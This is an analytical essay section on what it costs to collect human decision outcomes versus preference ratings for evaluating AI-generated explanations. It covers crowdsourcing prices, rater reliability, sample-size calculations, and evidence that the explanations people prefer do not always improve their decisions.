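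The check is worth repeating even if the policy stays the same, because readers can improve with practice. In Shu and colleagues' test, accuracy rose by about 4 points over 20 posts, after adjusting for differences between people. A predictor fitted mostly to beginners may therefore misjudge what helps more practiced readers. New AI models will also write posts with different giveaways, and the training data for a predictor built on rewrites by GPT-5.4 doesn't show how people react to hints about those giveaways.

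## What decision outcomes cost compared with preference ratings

A developer can get fresh labels for a policy's newest hints by having people make decisions or by asking them which hint they prefer. A single preference rating often costs as much as a single decision, but the developer needs far fewer ratings to tell two explanations apart. The value of that saving depends on how often the explanation people prefer is also the one that helps them.

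### What each label requires

Measuring a decision outcome requires a case with a known correct answer and a person who has not seen the case before. That person has to read the case and the explanation, then make a decision. They also need a reason to try, since someone on a flat fee earns just as much by clicking at random. A preference rating requires only two explanations and a rater. Nobody has to know the correct answer, and the same rater can compare other explanations of the same case.

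People who don't try raise the cost of both decision outcomes and preference ratings. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Of the 260 people recruited, 49 mostly picked ingredients that were not on the plate and got every question wrong. Keeping their answers would have shrunk every difference between groups by about a fifth, and making up for that would have taken about 50% more people. Excluding their answers but still paying them adds only about 23% to the cost.

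Exclusions can also distort a comparison. In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, 196 people failed an attention check, and 130 of them were in the group that worked without AI help. Bogani and colleagues suggest that these people were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden there. Excluding them left 85 people in that group, so each usable decision cost about two and a half times as much as it would have without exclusions. Those 85 may also have been unusually careful, which would make AI help look less useful than it was.

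Preference raters need checking too. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked people to rate pairs of chatbot answers. The first pair included a nonsense answer, which about 9% of the people who read the answers and 13% of those who listened to them preferred.

### Prices and times

Researchers rarely publish a price per decision, but some report the pay, the number of questions and the number of people excluded, which is enough to calculate one. In the main experiment of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether the food on a plate had more than a certain share of fat. In *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), people answered questions about charts that explained an AI's score for a credit application. The table also includes the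 meal study and the two studies by Bogani and colleagues.

| Task | Pay per person | Scored answers | People excluded | Pay per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an ingredient | $2.50 | 24 | 19% | $0.13 |
| Judging fat content | $5.00 | 24 | 10% | $0.23 |
| Sorting emails | £1.30 | 10 | 9% | $0.23 |
| Sorting birds | £1.30 | 10 | 38% | $0.32 |
| Questions about charts | $6.10 | 10 | 1% | $0.62 |

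The last column includes bonuses, such as the £5 that Bogani and colleagues gave to the five most accurate people in each group. It also includes pay for the people the researchers excluded, on the assumption that they were paid too. The chart study was expensive partly because people in two of its three groups had to ask a chatbot at least ten questions before answering, so their answers took much longer to collect.

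Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies, adds a fee to what participants earn. The fee is a third of those earnings for universities and non-profits and 42.857% for companies, according to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*. Prolific sets minimum pay at $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. A company that pays participants $12 an hour therefore spends about $17 an hour, including the fee.

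Based on these figures, the standard price of a usable decision is roughly 25 cents for a company. This assumes that each recipient spends three minutes on instructions and practice, then makes 20 decisions of 30 seconds each. It also assumes that the average bonus is 60 cents and that one person in ten is paid but has their decisions excluded.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that one preference rating costs about $1 or more from a human, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent from an AI model. The human price reflects how AI companies buy this data, usually through specialist vendors, with long agreed instructions and weekly batches over about six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000, and buyers often discard much of the early data.

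Short judgments by crowd workers are far cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid 8.3 cents per comment, including fees, to have German TikTok comments checked for hostility to immigrants. Some comments were judged by several people, so a single judgment cost about 5 cents. Each judgment took around 10 seconds, because half the comments had 14 words or fewer. GPT-5.2 did the same job for a tenth of a cent per comment.

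Reading time explains most of the difference between these prices. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, raters took 419 seconds to compare two long answers, which would cost a company about $2 per comparison at Prolific's recommended rate. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, raters took 79 seconds to read a conversation and rate two possible replies, which would cost about 38 cents.

Comparing two hints for one short post might take a rater 45 seconds. Under the same assumptions as for decisions, but without a bonus, a comparison costs about 29 cents. That is slightly more than a decision costs, because a rater reads two hints and a recipient reads one.

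### Preference ratings are noisy too

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and another 14 chose between the same translations in pairs. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the choices, so asking for comparisons instead of scores did not meaningfully improve agreement.

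Part of the problem was that individual raters were inconsistent. When they judged the same item again, the alpha between their earlier and later answers averaged 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices. Putting every rater's scores on the same scale raised agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28, and keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51. Even so, a reward model fitted to ratings of just 800 translations improved a translation system.

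A reliable score takes far fewer preference ratings than decisions. Broukhim and colleagues collected about nine ratings for each of 200 chatbot answers, both as text and as speech. The reliability of a single rating was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.5, often called moderate, takes four raters for text and three for speech, and reaching 0.8 takes 13 for text and nine for speech. In the running example, a score based on decisions needed 380 decisions to reach 0.8.

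These figures somewhat overstate how reliable preference ratings are. The 200 answers responded to 100 different prompts, so some of the reliability comes from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. When Broukhim and colleagues averaged the nine or so ratings of each answer, readers and listeners favored the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Ratings of written hints are therefore a poor guide for a developer whose hints will be read aloud.

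### The same comparison in labels and money

If 60% of all raters prefer one of two explanations, how many ratings does it take to establish which? The share has to be far enough from 50%, so with the usual two-sided 5% standard and 80% power, the number is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}\right)^2}{(q-0.5)^2},$$

where $q$ is the share who prefer the more popular explanation. At $q = 0.6$ this gives about 195 ratings. A 5-point gap in recipient accuracy takes about 2,940 decisions by the earlier formula, or 15 times as many.

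The factor of 15 is roughly the product of two factors of about four. The first arises because a rater compares the explanations directly, so the developer only checks one share against a fixed 50%. With decisions, the developer has to measure two averages, each on half the data, which takes about four times as many labels for the same gap. The second arises because the accuracy gap is only 5 points, while 60% is 10 points away from 50%.

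The table shows what these numbers cost under different assumptions. The costs for expert decisions are based on a rate of $150 an hour and two minutes per case.

| Label | Difference | Labels | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, short hints | 60% prefer one | 195 | $0.29 | $57 |
| Preference, short hints | 55% prefer one | 780 | $0.29 | $226 |
| Preference, long answers | 60% prefer one | 195 | $2 | $390 |
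| Preference, from a vendor | 60% prefer one | 195 | $10 | $1,950 |
| Decision, short hints | 10 points | 700 | $0.25 | $175 |
| Decision, short hints | 5 points | 2,940 | $0.25 | $735 |
| Decision, short hints | 2 points | 18,700 | $0.25 | $4,675 |
| Decision, by experts | 5 points | 2,940 | $5 | $14,700 |

In the basic case, decision outcomes cost 13 times as much as preference ratings. But the size of the difference being measured affects the cost as much as the type of label does. For example, establishing a 10-point gap in decision accuracy costs less than establishing that people prefer one explanation 55% of the time.

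Raters may also agree more than the table assumes. If 60% of people prefer one explanation, two random raters will agree only 52% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues cite agreement of 60% for music, 63% for chatbot answers and 73% to 77% for summaries. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, 63% agreement would mean that about three-quarters of them favor the same answer, and 29 ratings would be enough to detect that preference. Explanations from two successive versions of one policy will probably be harder to tell apart.

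An AI rater could supply 195 ratings for less than $2, but asking one model the same question 195 times would mostly repeat one rating, and the ratings would measure that model's preferences.

The table leaves out the price of correct answers, which preference ratings don't need. Shu and colleagues paid almost nothing for them because they already knew which posts a machine had written. But if an expert charges $20 to establish each answer, and the true gap between two policies varies between posts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the cheapest design that can detect an average gap of 5 points uses about 64 posts with 42 people per hint. It costs about $2,600, half of which pays for the answers.

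### When the cheaper label measures the wrong thing

All these prices are for answering different questions. The 195 ratings establish which explanation people like, and a developer who wants better decisions has to infer the rest. The usual way to account for this is to split the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

$$\text{error} = b^2 + \frac{v}{n}.$$

Here $b$ is the *bias*, the error that would remain with unlimited labels, $v$ is the variance that one label contributes, and $n$ is the number of labels. If a label costs $c$ and the budget is $B$, then $n = B/c$ and the second term is $vc/B$. A larger budget shrinks that term but does not change the bias.

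Decision outcomes from the right recipients and cases have no bias, so their error is just $v_d c_d/B$. Preference ratings have an error of $b^2 + v_p c_p/B$. The two are equal at a budget of

$$B^* = \frac{v_d c_d - v_p c_p}{b^2}.$$

Below $B^*$, preferences give the better estimate of the accuracy gap. Above it, decisions do.

To use the formula, we have to convert preferences into points of accuracy. Suppose that, on average, each percentage point of preference above 50% predicts half a point of accuracy, so a 60% preference predicts a 5-point accuracy gap. Then $v_p$ is 0.06 and $v_d$ is about 0.94. At the prices for short hints, $B^*$ is about $2,160 if the prediction is biased by 1 point, $240 if it is biased by 3 points, and $87 if it is biased by 5. Preferences are better only when the budget for a comparison is small or the bias is tiny.

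A developer doesn't know the bias for any particular pair of explanations. A more useful quantity is the correlation $r$, across many explanations, between how much people like an explanation and how accurate it makes them. Even if preferences are measured perfectly, they order two explanations correctly by accuracy only part of the time. The same success rate takes

$$\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}\times 95$$

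decisions per explanation, where 95 is the ratio of all other variance to the variance between explanations in the running example.

| Correlation of liking with accuracy | Correct order | Decisions per explanation that do as well | Cost for both explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 9 | $5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 32 | $16 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 91 | $46 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 405 | $203 |

If preference ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy, even unlimited ratings predict an explanation's accuracy no better than 32 decisions would. Establishing a 60% preference between two explanations costs $57. The same money would buy 114 decisions per explanation, enough to order the pair correctly about 76% of the time. Preference ratings compare better when explanations differ less in accuracy. If the standard deviation between explanations is 2 points instead of 5, unlimited ratings with the same correlation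 are as informative as about 200 decisions per explanation.

### How well liking predicts accuracy

In the experiment with plates of food, 65 people saw two kinds of explanation. One listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and the other showed similar plates. When asked to choose, 63% preferred the lists. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, and in those cases people were 81% accurate with lists and 78% with similar plates. When the AI was wrong, they were 48% accurate with lists and 63% with similar plates.

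Overall accuracy was about 73% with lists and 74% with similar plates, not a significant difference. A developer who went by preference would have lost almost no accuracy on average, but would have chosen the explanation that made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the same figures would put overall accuracy 6 points lower with the preferred explanation.

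The task changed which explanations people preferred. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked another 183 people to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the food themselves, and 62% preferred the similar plates. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, whereas someone judging the food can simply accept the AI's answer. Raters who compare two explanations side by side also have to study them, so their preferences may differ from those of people who use the explanations to decide. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

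*To Trust or to Think* compared ordinary explanations with designs that push people to think before accepting the AI's suggestion, for example by making them wait for it. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient to replace 27% of the time with these designs and 8% with ordinary explanations, although accuracy over all questions was nearly the same. The 19-point advantage did not show up when people rated, on a five-point scale, whether they would like to use the system often. They gave these designs 3.62 and ordinary explanations 3.78, and the difference was not significant.

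The same study found that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Because this correlation is across people rather than explanations, it doesn't establish that liking is a bad guide to an explanation's quality, though it is often taken as evidence of that. It could arise because some people like computer advice and follow it uncritically, whichever explanation comes with it.

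Raters can also misread what they are rating. Xuan and colleagues gave some people only a chart of how much each factor had contributed to a credit score. These people answered just 49% of questions correctly. They got 68% right when the chart had the information they needed, but often failed to notice when it didn't. A rater may therefore prefer a chart because they think it shows something that it doesn't.

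The studies of exam answers and law school admission questions described earlier had conflicting results. Each compared only a few kinds of explanation, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation needed for the table above. They do suggest that this correlation varies by task and is often well below 0.9.

A developer could estimate the correlation between liking and accuracy directly by collecting both labels for the same hints. Noise in both labels makes the observed correlation much smaller than the true one. With about four decisions and four ratings per hint, and ratings as reliable as those of written answers in the study by Broukhim and colleagues, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce an observed correlation of only 0.07. Detecting it would take about 1,400 hints and cost a little under $3,000. A study of this size would show that liking predicts accuracy to some extent, but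 would leave the strength of the relationship uncertain. It should include at least two hints per post, so that differences between posts don't produce a correlation by themselves.

### Screening with preferences, confirming with decisions

Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data as low-noise and high-bias. That is accurate if the goal is to please people, but if the goal is correct decisions, human preferences are biased too, and decision outcomes are the noisy but unbiased label. This suggests using the cheaper preference labels to reduce the number of candidates and decision outcomes to choose among the rest.

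In the earlier example of ten hints, testing each on 100 decisions and picking the top scorer gained about 5.5 points over an average hint. With the same 1,000 decisions, the developer could instead test only the three hints that people like most, using about 333 decisions for each. If the correlation between liking and accuracy is 0.5, this gains about 6.0 points, before counting the cost of the ratings. If the correlation is zero, it gains only 3.7, because the best hint has probably been discarded. Screening helps when the correlation is above about 0.4, but it adds only about half a point at 0.5 and loses about 1.8 points at zero. Keeping a few less popular hints in the final test reduces the risk of discarding the best one and also shows whether liking predicts accuracy.

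Choosing which pairs to compare can make the screening stage much cheaper. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the ranking of 100 items. In each round, their best method paired items whose results so far made the outcome hard to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking. The raters were simulated, so real savings may be smaller. Better pairing also reduces only the noise, so hints are still ranked by popularity rather than by their effect on decisions.

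AI models can do most of the rating. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label every pair in two preference datasets, then fitted a reward model to those labels. They kept the labels that strongly matched the reward model's scores, reversed those that most strongly contradicted them, and sent doubtful pairs near the contradictory end of the range to human raters. After several rounds, the labels were about as accurate as those of a fully human-labeled dataset, with 6% to 7% of the human work.

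This method would not carry over directly to decisions. It works because a human rater can correct a wrong label, and in those datasets the human choice counted as the right answer. A single human decision is too noisy to correct a label, so each type of hint that the model is unsure about would need hundreds of decisions instead of one.

### Decisions from volunteers and product users

Shu and colleagues paid nothing for the 21,263 decisions that volunteers made on their website in four months. At 25 cents each, those decisions would have cost about $5,300, or $1,300 a month, which is not much compared with the salary of anyone waiting for the data. A company with money to spend would probably do better to pay recipients and finish sooner, unless it needs many times more decisions or wants people who are there by choice.

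Volunteers who visit a website to test themselves on AI text may be more interested in it, and more skilled, than most readers. If each visitor sees a randomly chosen hint, a comparison between two hints is still unbiased for those visitors, but the hint that works better for them may not work better for other readers.

Products can supply far more labels. Many chatbots let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. Such ratings are easy to collect but can be nearly useless. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to improve translations of product titles on a shopping website, using customers' 148,000 star ratings of about 70,000 titles. Training on the ratings failed, although similar methods had worked with simulated feedback. The researchers blamed unreliable ratings and proposed learning from what customers did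 in a search task instead.

What users do can also show whether their decisions were right, and because users have a stake in the result, they don't need bonuses or attention checks. But the outcome may not be known for a long time. A bank takes several years to learn whether a loan was a good decision, and by then it will have replaced the model that wrote the explanation.

For some decisions, no one ever learns what the right answer was. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants would repay. With one explanation, loan officers approve 60 applicants, of whom 54 repay. With another, they approve 40, of whom 38 repay. If the bank judged the explanations only by the loans it made, it would prefer the second, with 95% repaid instead of 90%. But with the second explanation, the officers turned away 32 people who would have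 repaid, compared with 16 with the first. Across all 100 applicants, the officers made the right decision for 78 with the first explanation and 66 with the second.

A bank could correct for this by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. Each one who defaults might cost the bank thousands of dollars, so paying recipients 25 cents to judge old loans with known results is cheap by comparison. But those recipients would not be the bank's own officers, so the bank would still need to check that the explanation helps its officers too.
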